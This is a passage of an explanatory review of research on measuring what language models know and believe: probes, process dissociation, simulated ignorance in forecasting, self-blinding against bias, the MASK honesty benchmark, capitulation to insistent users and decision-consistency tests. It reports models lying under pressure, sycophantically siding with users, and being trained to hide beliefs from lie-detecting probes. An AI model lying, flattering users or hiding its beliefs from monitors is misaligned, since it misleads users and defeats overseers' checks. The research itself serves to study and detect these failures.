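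Their measure takes every pair of a right and a wrong answer to a question and counts how often the right one gets the higher score. If $A$ is the set of right answers, $W$ the set of wrong ones and $S$ the scoring method, then

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (a, w) \text{ with } S(a) > S(w)}{|A| \times |W|}$$

This measure resembles the AUROC used for confidence, but it compares answers to the same question. The researchers used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They collected possible answers by sampling 1,000 replies to each question and added the right answer if it hadn't come up.

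The researchers scored every answer in four ways. Three use the language model's output probabilities: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The fourth uses a *probe*, a simple statistical model trained on examples to predict from the language model's internal numbers whether an answer is right.

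The table gives the scores for the question of who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Adjusted for length | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
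| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma 2 9B usually answers "BMW", but the probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones. One of those right answers, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in the 1,000 replies.

Averaged over the three models, $K$ was 40% higher with the probe than with the best of the other methods. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

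The practical gain was small. Models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly when they always chose the most probable token. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 replies raised accuracy to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

Under Gekhman and colleagues' definition, the probe must beat *every* method based on output probabilities, but they tested only three. Asking the model whether an answer is true worked much better than the other two, so another way of asking might bring the results even closer to the probe's. The probe also had the advantage of training on labelled examples, which the other methods lacked. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context may bring out some knowledge that appears hidden. Gekhman and colleagues' results can't rule that out, because they used only one wording of each question.

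### What a probe may be detecting

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) show how a probe can predict which answers are right without having found anything the model treats as true. They rebuilt a probe designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, which rates single statements as true or false, and trained it on LLaMA 30B's internal activations. The probe was right 81 to 83% of the time on scientific facts it hadn't seen in training.

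They then tested the probe on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Its accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%, which is worse than chance. A probe that ignored the word "not" would give a statement and its negation the same rating, so an accuracy of 82% on the originals would become about 18% on the negations. The actual probe did better than that but still didn't handle negation properly. Even after training on the original facts and on 550 negated statements about companies, it was right only 53 to 60% of the time.

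More varied training might fix a probe's errors on negated statements, but Levinstein and Herrmann expect similar problems with other properties. Researchers can train a probe only on statements whose truth they already know. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that such statements are often easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe that detects either of these properties will look as accurate as a probe that detects truth until someone uses it on a disputed question.

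Herrmann and Levinstein therefore set four requirements for treating something inside a model as a belief:

- It should be *accurate* on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- It should be *coherent*, so that rephrasing a statement leaves it the same and negating the statement reverses it.
- It should be *uniform*, so that one way of reading it works for cities as well as for numbers.
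- The model should *use* it when producing text.

Researchers can test whether a model uses particular internal numbers by changing them. If changing the numbers that supposedly mark "Paris is in France" as true makes the model call the statement false, the model was probably using those numbers.

The study of hidden knowledge meets some of these objections. The probe ranks candidate answers to the same question, so it can't succeed just by recognising an easy topic. But the researchers tested only four kinds of fact, with no negations or rewordings, and they didn't alter the model's internal numbers to see whether its answers changed. The requirement that the model use what the probe detects is especially hard to meet in the most striking cases, where the model never gives the correct answer in 1,000 attempts. Whatever the probe detected had little influence on those replies, though it might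 still affect how the model handles another task.

These objections are stronger against reading beliefs from a probe than against reading stored knowledge. A strong association between "Volvo B58" and "Volvo Buses" in the parameters is stored information, even if the model doesn't treat it as true in any broader sense. Finding that association may be enough for someone who wants to know whether further training could get the model to recall the fact.

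More recent probes still have trouble detecting what a model believes. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 reasoning models to hold hidden beliefs that they would contradict in their answers, and confirmed the beliefs by reading the models' thinking text. When a prompt told the model to lie, two kinds of probe and a method based on output probabilities worked better in more capable models. All three did much worse on the models trained to hide a belief. Another model that read the thinking text still detected the lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers), partly because Cooney had counted only beliefs that were readable in that text.

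## Can opposing instructions separate what a model knows from what it says?

In 1991, the psychologist Larry Jacoby proposed *process dissociation*, a method for separating memory from habit. Someone who completes the letters "mar" as "market" may remember the word from a list they studied, or it may simply come to mind. The method gives people two instructions, one under which memory and habit produce the same answer and one under which they work against each other.

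Under the *inclusion* instruction, people complete the letters with a word from the list or, if they can't remember one, with the first word that comes to mind. Under the *exclusion* instruction, they must use a word that wasn't on the list. Someone who remembers studying "market" will avoid it and write, say, "marble". Anyone who still writes "market" presumably thought of it without remembering that it was on the list.

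Let $R$ be the probability that a person recollects the studied word, and $A$ the probability that it comes to mind automatically. The probabilities of writing the word under inclusion ($I$) and exclusion ($E$) are then

$$I = R + A(1-R), \qquad E = A(1-R)$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves $R$, and the second then gives $A$:

$$R = I - E, \qquad A = \frac{E}{1-R}$$

If people write the studied word 60% of the time under inclusion and 20% under exclusion, $R$ is 0.40 and $A$ is $0.20/0.60 \approx 0.33$. Some people would write "market" without seeing the list, so researchers compare $A$ with how often that happens.

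The equations assume that recollection and habit are independent, so that a word is equally likely to come to mind automatically whether or not the person recollects it. The same data give an $A$ of 0.60 if every recollected word would also have come to mind automatically, and 0.20 if none would have. $R$ is 0.40 in all three cases, so the assumption matters mainly for the estimate of habit. Tim Curran and Douglas Hintzman argued in 1995 that words that are easy to recollect also tend to come to mind easily, which would make the usual estimate of $A$ too low. Jacoby and colleagues defended the independence assumption. The equations also leave out any general tendency to favour one response. A later model, conjoint recognition, has a separate parameter for response bias, according to *Episodic source memory over distribution by quantum-like dynamics* (2018).

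### What the method would need from a model

Studies that give language models Jacoby's pair of instructions are hard to find, and there may be none. The closest is *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), which compares models and people but uses repetition instead of those instructions. One of its experiments tests whether earlier exposure to a word makes a model more likely to complete a sentence with it. For example, about 9% of people complete "James had to see his doctor about his ___" with "rash", and the experiment tests whether a model is more likely to do so after seeing that word.

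The method could be adapted to stored facts. The inclusion prompt might be "How many full years did George III reign? Guess if you don't know", and the exclusion prompt "Give a plausible length for George III's reign that you know to be wrong". A model that knows the answer should answer 59 to the first and give a different number for the second, while a model that only tends to write 59 near the king's name would answer 59 to both.

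This works only if the model can set its knowledge aside when the prompt tells it to. Suppose a model recollects 60% of the facts in a test and has no habits at all, but obeys the exclusion instruction only half the time. Its scores would be $I = 0.60$ and $E = 0.30$, and the equations would give $R = 0.30$ and $A \approx 0.43$, so half of its knowledge would be mistaken for habit. Avoiding one word is also fairly easy. Researchers often ask models to answer as if they didn't know a fact, which is harder.

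### Forecasting events that have already happened

Researchers who test forecasting would like to use old questions because the answers are already available. But a recent model's training data may include those answers. One proposed solution is to tell the model to use only what people knew before a certain date.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 were settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest after the latest. The models estimated the probability of "yes", with or without an instruction to use only information from before 1 January 2023.

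The Brier score measures the error of such a forecast. If the forecast is $p$ and the outcome $y$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the score is $(p-y)^2$. A forecast of 0.9 for something that happens scores 0.01, and a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. Without the instruction, the models averaged about 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. The instruction closed 48% of this gap overall, 91% for business questions and 33% for politics.

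Some leaks were obvious, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. It wrote that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified and gave a probability of 1. But an automated check found explicit references to later events in under 2% of the models' written reasoning, so most of the leakage didn't show in the text. The three reasoning models had a larger remaining gap than the other six (0.086 against 0.064). Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning teaches models to write a plausible argument for an answer they already have. They can't test this explanation with their data because the two groups differ in many other ways.

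Part of the remaining gap might come from how far ahead the events were rather than from leakage. A forecaster in January 2023 would be predicting the older outcomes at most about 15 months ahead and the newer ones at least two years ahead, and distant events are usually harder to predict. Li and colleagues point out that human forecasters did about equally well on both sets (0.232 and 0.243), but those forecasters answered each question when it opened, with current news.

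Their comparison of two models on the same questions avoids this problem. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered the last three months of 2024, but GPT-5.1's did not. On questions about that period, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), although DeepSeek was slightly worse on questions that were new to both models (0.23 against 0.21). The instruction evidently didn't stop DeepSeek from using what it had read. With only two models, though, the comparison doesn't show how much of the 52% is leakage.

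### Ignoring a fact and never seeing it

If an unwanted fact is in the prompt, a researcher can delete it and see what the model would have said without it. This test doesn't work for a fact stored in the model's parameters, such as an election result, because the researcher can't remove it for just one question. People can't run the test on themselves either. Someone who has learned how a story ended can't go back to not knowing, and studies of hindsight bias show that people are poor at imagining what they would have thought.

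Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared telling a model to ignore race and gender with deleting them from the prompt. They gave GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B 65 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision had versions that varied the applicant's race and gender, and one that left out both. They measured each answer as the log-odds of "yes" against "no" and calculated how far the answers were, on average, from the answer to the version without race and gender.

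| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no added instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| A request to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| The full case, then a redacted copy to answer instead | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from what the models said when they actually lacked the information, and the instruction closest to "simulate not knowing" moved them furthest. Yet the first three instructions partly reduced the models' preference for particular groups, and the redacted copy removed any detectable preference. Measuring only the average difference between groups would therefore have made the instructions look partly successful.

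Some of the added distance probably has nothing to do with race or gender. Asking Qwen to answer as if it didn't know made it much more likely to say "yes" in general, so the wording seems to have changed how the model made the decision. Log-odds can also make a harmless change look large. An increase of 3.85 raises a probability of 50% to 98%, but it raises 99.9% only to 99.998%, which would almost never change the decision.

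The models did much better when they consulted a copy of themselves that had seen only the redacted case. They usually adopted the copy's answer, which brought them closer to the blind answers than they had been with no instruction. But when Christian and Mazor gave them a tool for calling a copy, they used it in at most 35% of cases, even when told to ignore the applicant's race and gender.

The same study used 60 disputes between two people, such as roommates who disagree about the dishes, and labelled one side as the user's. GPT-4.1 favoured whichever side had that label, by 9.34 on the log-odds scale. An instruction not to be sycophantic (not to side with users just to please them) made it favour the other side instead, by 5.94. When a blind copy supplied a verdict, GPT-4.1 accepted it 83% of the time if it favoured the user and 76% if it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the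 model was sometimes knowingly sycophantic. A milder explanation is that the model weighed the copy's verdict against its own view of the dispute, which the label had already shifted.

### Contradicting a belief under pressure

Researchers can study a model's honesty without making it forget anything, by comparing its answers when it has a reason to mislead with its answers when it has none. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,500 factual claims. For each claim, a "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some goal, such as winning a grant or protecting a company's reputation. Separate neutral prompts elicit the model's answer about the same claim. If the model's statement under pressure contradicts its neutral answer, MASK counts the statement as a lie, even if it is true.

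A model that answers at random would often contradict itself without lying, so MASK first checks that it has a stable answer. The leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *MASK*, gives the example "Can living woolly mammoths be found in the San Diego Zoo?" The model answers this question three separate times. If the answers agree, it also gets two related questions, and its replies must fit the first answer. A model that fails either step has "no belief" about the claim, and its statement under pressure can't count as a lie. (Claims about numbers get only the repeated question.)

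Among the models Ren and colleagues list, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. No model clearly stated its belief under pressure in more than 46% of cases. Models trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more. A second language model labeled all the answers, and its final labels matched human ones in 86.4% of a sample of 150, so small differences between models don't mean much.

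Scores have risen a lot since then. On Scale Labs' private set of 500 claims, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72 without thinking and 82 with it, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95 with thinking, and the top score is about 96. But the score is the percentage of cases in which the model does not lie, so it includes evasive replies and cases with no belief, which make up about 25 to 35% of the total. A model that scores 96 and is evasive or has no belief in 30% of cases states its belief in only 66%.

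This way of scoring can also reward inconsistency. Suppose two models lie in 40% of the cases where they have a belief. One that always has a belief scores 60, while one that has none in 30% of cases lies in 28% of all cases and scores 72. The forum post *smarter models lie less* makes a similar complaint, though it accepts that more capable models now lie less on this test. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) instead counts only replies that match the model's belief. Most of the models it compares score around 45%, and gpt-oss-120b scores 88.3%. The report also uses a normalised score, which leaves out cases where the model's belief is unclear.

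Newer models aren't always more honest under pressure. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of an Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% on MASK and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.3%. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. Mythos 5.1 more often followed system prompts that told it to assert something it knew was false, when it judged that this would cause little harm.

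These statements may not all be lies. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's belief and is meant to make someone accept it. They designed the scenarios to meet the second condition and didn't test it separately for each reply. They left out obvious role-play, but about a fifth of the private set consists of requests to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and another eighth consists of requests to produce disinformation. A misleading press release written on request may well be harmful, but it differs from the neutral answer partly because the model was given a different task.

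MASK also tests more than stored knowledge. In 27% of the private set, the system prompt gives the model the relevant fact and encourages it to tell the user something else, so the "belief" in those cases is what the model has just read.

### Asking again after a false answer

A model may also give a false answer because a user keeps insisting on it. The conversation doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't erase the fact, but it may make the fact harder for the model to produce. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) tested this by asking the model again after it had given in.

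The researchers began with 1,500 factual questions and, for each model, kept only those it answered correctly in two different wordings. For the eight models they ran locally, this was between 1.5% and 21% of the questions. A user then contradicted the model, asserted a wrong answer, insisted on it, and finally cited an authority. As soon as the model adopted the wrong answer, the researchers saved the conversation and ran several separate follow-ups. One asked again in the same conversation, one asked in a fresh conversation, and one tested whether the model could recognise the right answer. Others asked after a few unrelated exchanges.

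Llama 3.2 3B and R1-Distill-Qwen 7B gave in at similar rates, on 300 of 313 questions and 62 of 67 respectively, but their answers differed when they were asked those questions again. In the same conversation, Llama answered only 8% of its 300 correctly, while R1-Distill-Qwen answered all 62 correctly. In a fresh conversation, Llama answered 89% of the 300 correctly.

However, the two questions were worded differently, and only the fresh one included an instruction to answer independently from the model's own knowledge. Dutta and colleagues therefore ran a controlled version on 46 of Llama's false answers. They kept the final question the same and changed only the text before it. The question always ended "Answer now from your own knowledge, disregarding any prior claims."

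| What Llama 3.2 3B saw before the final question | Correct answers out of 46 |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 16 |
| Only the original question and its own correct answer | 32 |
| The original question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 |
| Nothing | 41 |

The first row shows the same weakness as the instructions to ignore race and gender. Llama gave about 90% of these answers when the false claims were absent, but only about a third when it was explicitly told to disregard them. The difference between the first and third rows is far too large to be chance. Similar comparisons for a Qwen and a DeepSeek model found no reliable difference, so the problem may be limited to particular models.

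A reply marked wrong in the same conversation doesn't always mean the model still accepts the false claim. In an earlier run of 126 such tests, five models gave 68 correct answers, 20 repeats of the false answer, 36 refusals or hedges, and 2 other answers. The strict scoring also rejected some correct answers. In three of its eight failures in fresh conversations, R1-Distill-Qwen 7B gave the right answer in a full sentence instead of the name alone.

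Starting a new conversation isn't a safe general remedy, because users are sometimes right. Dutta and colleagues tried a rule that checked any changed answer in two fresh conversations and kept the result only if both agreed. The rule removed the last 2 of 200 persistent false answers, but when the user's correction was right, it also reduced the number of correct answers from 163 of 200 to none.

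### Telling a model whom to trust

A prompt can also tell the model which source to trust when sources conflict. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They took facts the models could state correctly, such as that the illustrator George Auriol worked in Paris, and added false claims, such as that he worked in London. One instruction told the model to trust its own knowledge if there was a conflict, and another told it to treat the user's input as authoritative.

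As the models reasoned towards an answer, the study copied their internal states into a separate run that started "Sure, I'll tell you about" and recorded whether the resulting text named the true answer or the false one. The score is the share of tests that named the true answer minus the share that named the false one. If the true answer is Paris, and 60% of tests name Paris and 20% name London, the score is 0.4. The table gives median scores.

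| Prompt | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| False answer mentioned in an unrelated sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| False answer asserted | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| False answer asserted, "trust your own knowledge" | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| False answer asserted, "the user is authoritative" | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The two instructions shifted the models' values in the expected directions, but telling Gemma to trust its own knowledge brought its value only to about zero, far below the 0.45 it had without the false claim. Llama's value also stayed well below its starting point. As in the other experiments, a model told to disregard a claim was in a different state from one that had never seen it.

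Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call these internal states beliefs because the states guide what the model does. When they strengthened the state for the answer a model hadn't chosen, the balance of probability moved towards that answer in 67 to 85% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. These shifts, which counted however small they were, are evidence that the states affect the output, but not that the model took the answer to be true. A model that has to follow the user will probably write more about London in its reasoning, and this alone could make London easier to read from its internal states.

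### How neutral is a neutral prompt?

Most of these experiments compare a model's answer under some influence with its answer to a prompt meant to be neutral, but a different neutral prompt might have produced a different baseline answer. The fresh question in *Knowledge After Collapse*, for example, was hardly neutral because it urged the model to rely on its own knowledge. Small technical choices can also affect the results. When Dutta and colleagues reran the whole-conversation test on Llama with corrected settings, the model's score rose from 7 to 16 out of 46.

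MASK's baseline prompts can contain some framing and still be useful, as long as they give the model no reason to say something false. This requirement is easiest to meet for plain facts, where Calderon and colleagues found that formal and casual wordings gave about the same overall scores. It is much harder to meet for estimates or opinions. Ren and colleagues exclude contested questions from MASK, which avoids part of the problem but means that its results provide little evidence about such questions.

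They also checked their results with a follow-up prompt. After GPT-4o had replied under pressure, they tried to take it out of its role and asked whether its statement had been true. In the cases that MASK had classified as honest or lying, GPT-4o's answers agreed with those classifications 83.6% of the time. This supports the method, though asking whether a statement was true can itself suggest that it wasn't.

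The consistency check protects against random answers, but it can't detect a falsehood that a model has been trained to give in every ordinary reply. Cooney's models, for example, learned to contradict their hidden beliefs when asked about them. If such a model gave the same false answer three times and answered the two related questions consistently with it, MASK would record the falsehood as the model's belief. It would then count the model as honest if it repeated the falsehood under pressure, and as lying if the pressure made it tell the truth.

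## Do answers to different questions reflect one underlying belief?

MASK treats the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions as the model's belief. This assumes that the model has a belief and that its answers express it, but there is no agreement on what it would take for a model to have one.

*Interpretationists* hold that a system has a belief if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it is rational and has that belief. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of kidney disease at 40%, recommends a test, and accepts a bet that pays if the patient is ill. If a 40% degree of belief explains all three replies, an interpretationist can ascribe that belief to the model without examining its internal workings.

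A sceptic would say that the three replies are separate pieces of text. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that a model's stated probabilities have no connection to anything else it writes. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its way of reaching it. Evolution favoured people for leaving descendants rather than for believing truths, but they still track the truth in some areas. A model might too, if doing so helps it predict text.

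Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal a model's beliefs. Experimenters can encourage people to report honest probabilities by paying them according to the Brier score. Someone who reports a probability $x$ gets $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the event happens and $1-x^2$ dollars if it doesn't. A person who thinks the event is 70% likely expects 79 cents from reporting 0.7 and only 70 cents from reporting 1. A model can't receive the money, and offering it may give the model no incentive to report honestly. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation that meets their standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

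Some researchers take no position in this dispute. For example, *BASIL* (2025), a study of sycophancy, uses "belief" to mean the probability a model reports when asked, without assuming that this probability corresponds to any internal state.

### Stated answers and revealed beliefs

In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of reading a belief from open-weight models. For the "stated answer", they asked a multiple-choice question, such as how likely a fair die is to land on 2. For the "revealed belief", they gave the model a description of the die ending in "The die lands on face" and read the probability it assigned to each number as the next token.

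Models' stated probabilities often disagreed with their next-token probabilities. Models that correctly stated a probability of 1/6 still favoured 1 when they continued the sentence. In another test, a person in the text chose at random between four equally likely options, A to D. Llama 3 70B almost always stated the right probability, but it gave one of the options a next-token probability of about 0.60 instead of the correct 0.25.

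"Revealed belief" is a misleading name for the second measure. To continue a story about a die, a model has to predict which number a writer would put next, and writers may not choose numbers evenly. When asked for a random digit, people tend to say 7 even if they know that every digit is equally likely. The gap between the two measures may therefore come from the change in task, and the comparison doesn't show that the next-token probabilities are the model's real belief. Token confidence has a similar problem, since it can change with the prompt while the answer stays the same.

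### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder asked their 16 questions about each case in separate conversations and tested whether one number could account for all the replies. These were the questions about kidney disease:

| Request | Versions |
|---|---|
| Give the probability of disease as a number | 1 |
| Choose a level from "very unlikely" to "very likely" | 1 |
| Choose one of five probability ranges | 1 |
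| Decide whether to screen the patient, with no rule given | 1 |
| Screen if the probability is at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3% | 4 |
| Accept or decline a bet that gains 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise | 4 |
| Decide whether to screen if a miss costs 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as much as a false alarm | 4 |

The 500 patients came from an American health survey. Smolin and Wilder also used 500 moments from games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and 500 comparisons from social science experiments. For each comparison, the model had to predict which of two conditions would produce the higher average. Nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, answered all the questions and gave about 216,000 replies. Every prompt included an instruction to write out the reasoning first.

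Their statistical model gives each case a latent belief $z$ between 0 and 1. The model's numerical probability report varies randomly around $z$, which fixes the scale. For a yes-or-no decision, where $a=1$ means acting (by screening the patient, for example), the rule is

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a=1) = \alpha + \beta\,\operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(z) = \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

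Each decision prompt has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The model's decision threshold is $\operatorname{logit}(z) = -\alpha/\beta$, where it is equally likely to act or not. A large $\beta$ means the model switches sharply from one choice to the other near this threshold.

For example, a model with $\beta = 4$ and $\alpha = 4\log 2$ has a threshold of 1/3. It acts 94% of the time when its latent belief is 0.5, and 6% of the time when it is 0.2. A model with $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = \log 2$ has the same threshold, but acts 67% and 33% of the time at those beliefs. The second model's choices still depend on its belief, but they are much harder to predict.

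The test is only meaningful if the rule is this simple, because a complicated enough formula could encode any pattern of replies in a single number. Smolin and Wilder therefore require $\beta$ to be positive, so that a higher degree of belief always makes acting more likely. They also tried more flexible curves and two latent numbers for each case, but neither noticeably improved the predictions.

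They set aside a fifth of the cases for testing. For each of these, they estimated $z$ from the three probability questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated $z$ from the decisions to predict the probability answers. They scored the predictions with the *concordance index*, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. It extends the AUROC to replies with more than two possible values, and random predictions again score 0.5. Predictions for the capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in the models' replies. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower.

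The statistical model could also predict the most capable models' decisions when it had not been fitted to that kind of decision or that subject. For instance, after being fitted to the thresholds and bets, it could predict decisions based on how bad an error would be.

A single question may be enough to measure the belief of a strong model. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions based on the numerical probability alone with predictions based on all the other replies. In the best models, the numerical probability kept more than 90% of the full set's improvement over chance, and in weak models it kept considerably less. For example, if the full set gave a concordance of 0.90 and the numerical probability gave 0.88, the probability would keep $0.38/0.40 = 95\%$ of the improvement over the chance level of 0.50.

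These results are good evidence that a capable model's replies are connected. They are weaker evidence that the replies come from a single belief, because all 16 prompts contain the same facts about the patient. Two doctors who have never met would also tend to agree on which patients are at higher risk. Using one model's reports to predict another model's decisions would show how much of the agreement comes from the shared facts.

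### The same decision in three framings

The thresholds, bets and penalties in the table form matched sets, extending the earlier example of a 2:1 bet. The model should act when its probability is above $1/(r+1)$, whether a bet gains $r$ points and risks 1 or a miss is penalized $r$ times as much as a false alarm. This threshold is 33.3% when $r=2$ and 5% when $r=19$.

Smolin and Wilder plotted three models' fitted thresholds against the thresholds in the instructions. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B showed strong framing effects, while GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to following the instructions and showed little framing effect. The weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing.

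Smolin and Wilder point out that a model's reluctance to bet could reflect risk aversion rather than a mistake. The model would then have a reason to treat the bet differently, and the change would not be purely a framing artefact. But the prompts give gains and losses in points, and it isn't clear why a model should be risk-averse about points.

The fitted thresholds also show that a model can rank cases consistently without applying the stated rule correctly. If it accepts the 2:1 bet only when its belief is above 60%, we can predict its choices from its belief, even though its threshold is wrong. Smolin and Wilder think many weaker models are like this, with degrees of belief that guide their choices but don't work as exact probabilities.

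### Whose belief does a reply measure?

A model that reasons before answering may reach different conclusions about the same patient in different conversations. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain. They then continued each piece five times with a request for a probability, which gave 25 reports per case.

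If $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between pieces of reasoning and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between reports that share the same reasoning, the share due to reasoning is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

This is the *intraclass correlation coefficient*. It is 0.5 if, for example, both standard deviations are 10 percentage points. The measured values were typically around 0.5, so about half the variation in the reports on a case depended on which reasoning the model wrote. The coefficient doesn't show how large that variation was. Reports of 39%, 40% and 41% could give the same value as reports of 20%, 40% and 60%.

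A follow-up experiment suggests that the differences matter for decisions. The researchers took 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all 16 questions after each one. Replies that followed the same piece of reasoning usually predicted each other better than they predicted replies that followed a different piece, sometimes much better. The facts of the case were the same in both comparisons, so they can't explain the advantage. This is probably the study's best evidence that something like a belief forms during the reasoning and guides the later replies.

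Predictions across different pieces of reasoning were still clearly better than chance. The parameters therefore seem to give a model a general leaning on each case, which the reasoning in a conversation then shifts up or down. Philosophers have proposed several candidates for what holds a belief, including the trained model, the model in one conversation, and the model while it plays a particular character. These results suggest that the choice among them depends on what a researcher wants to know. To estimate the general leaning, a researcher should average reports over several independent conversations. To explain a single decision, they should ask for the probability in the conversation that produced it, or in a copy of that conversation that starts from the same reasoning.

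### Does the report contain what the decision used?

A model's stated probability can predict its decisions well and still leave out information the model used to make them. Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same 30% risk of a disease, and 30 of them have it. If the stated risk reflects everything the model has worked out about their health, the model should diagnose the disease at about the same rate in ill and healthy patients. If it diagnoses the disease in 20 of the 30 ill patients and only 10 of the 70 healthy ones, it must have used information missing from the stated risk.

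Yamin and colleagues turned this into a test. With $a$ for the decision, $\theta$ for the patient's true condition and $p$ for the reported probability, the requirement is

$$a \perp \theta \mid p$$

In words, among patients with the same report, the decision adds no information about who is ill. This doesn't depend on the model's goals or how it weighs misses against false alarms. A cautious model will diagnose more people than a bold one, but neither model's decisions should identify the ill better than its reports do.

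The researchers tested GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, including heart disease and diabetes. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test, so the decisions always contained some extra information.

Adding the decision to the report usually improved predictions of the patient's true condition only slightly. It reduced the average squared error by about 15% for Llama and by 5 to 6% for the other models. For DeepSeek and GPT-5 at minimal effort, the average reduction was too uncertain to rule out no improvement. The heart disease task had the largest average reduction, 16%.

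Some of the extra information may come from the experiment's design. Yamin and colleagues asked for the report and the decision in separate conversations to keep one from influencing the other. But if each conversation produces its own reasoning, a second reply can add information, just as a second opinion can. Rounding could also contribute, since a model that reports 30% for risks of both 28% and 32% may still treat the two patients differently. In either case, the failed test wouldn't mean that the model was keeping part of its belief out of the report.

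Another test checked whether the models' choices moved in a consistent direction as their reported probabilities rose. They clearly did in nine combinations of model and task. Only Llama on the fever task clearly failed. In the other six combinations, the data were compatible with a consistent direction but didn't establish it.

Passing both tests wouldn't prove that a report is sincere. Yamin and colleagues show that a model which passes behaves just like some roughly rational decision-maker who holds the reported belief, but a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could behave that way too.

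The researchers also checked whether the models' reports obeyed the rules of probability. If a model gives patients under 60 a 10% risk and older patients a 30% risk, and thinks a patient is equally likely to be in either group, it should give that patient a 20% risk. The models' reports broke this rule by much more than a simple statistical predictor did, even when the models had done well on the decision tests. A report can therefore be a useful guide to a model's decision even if it is inconsistent with the model's other reports.

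### When the stakes change the belief

Small models often fail a simpler test, in which they give the probability and the decision in the same reply. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models with at most 12 billion parameters. One case describes a student who has failed every course so far. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to help a student who drops out costs 1,000, so the college should offer support if the risk of dropping out is above $100/1{,}100 \approx 9\%$.

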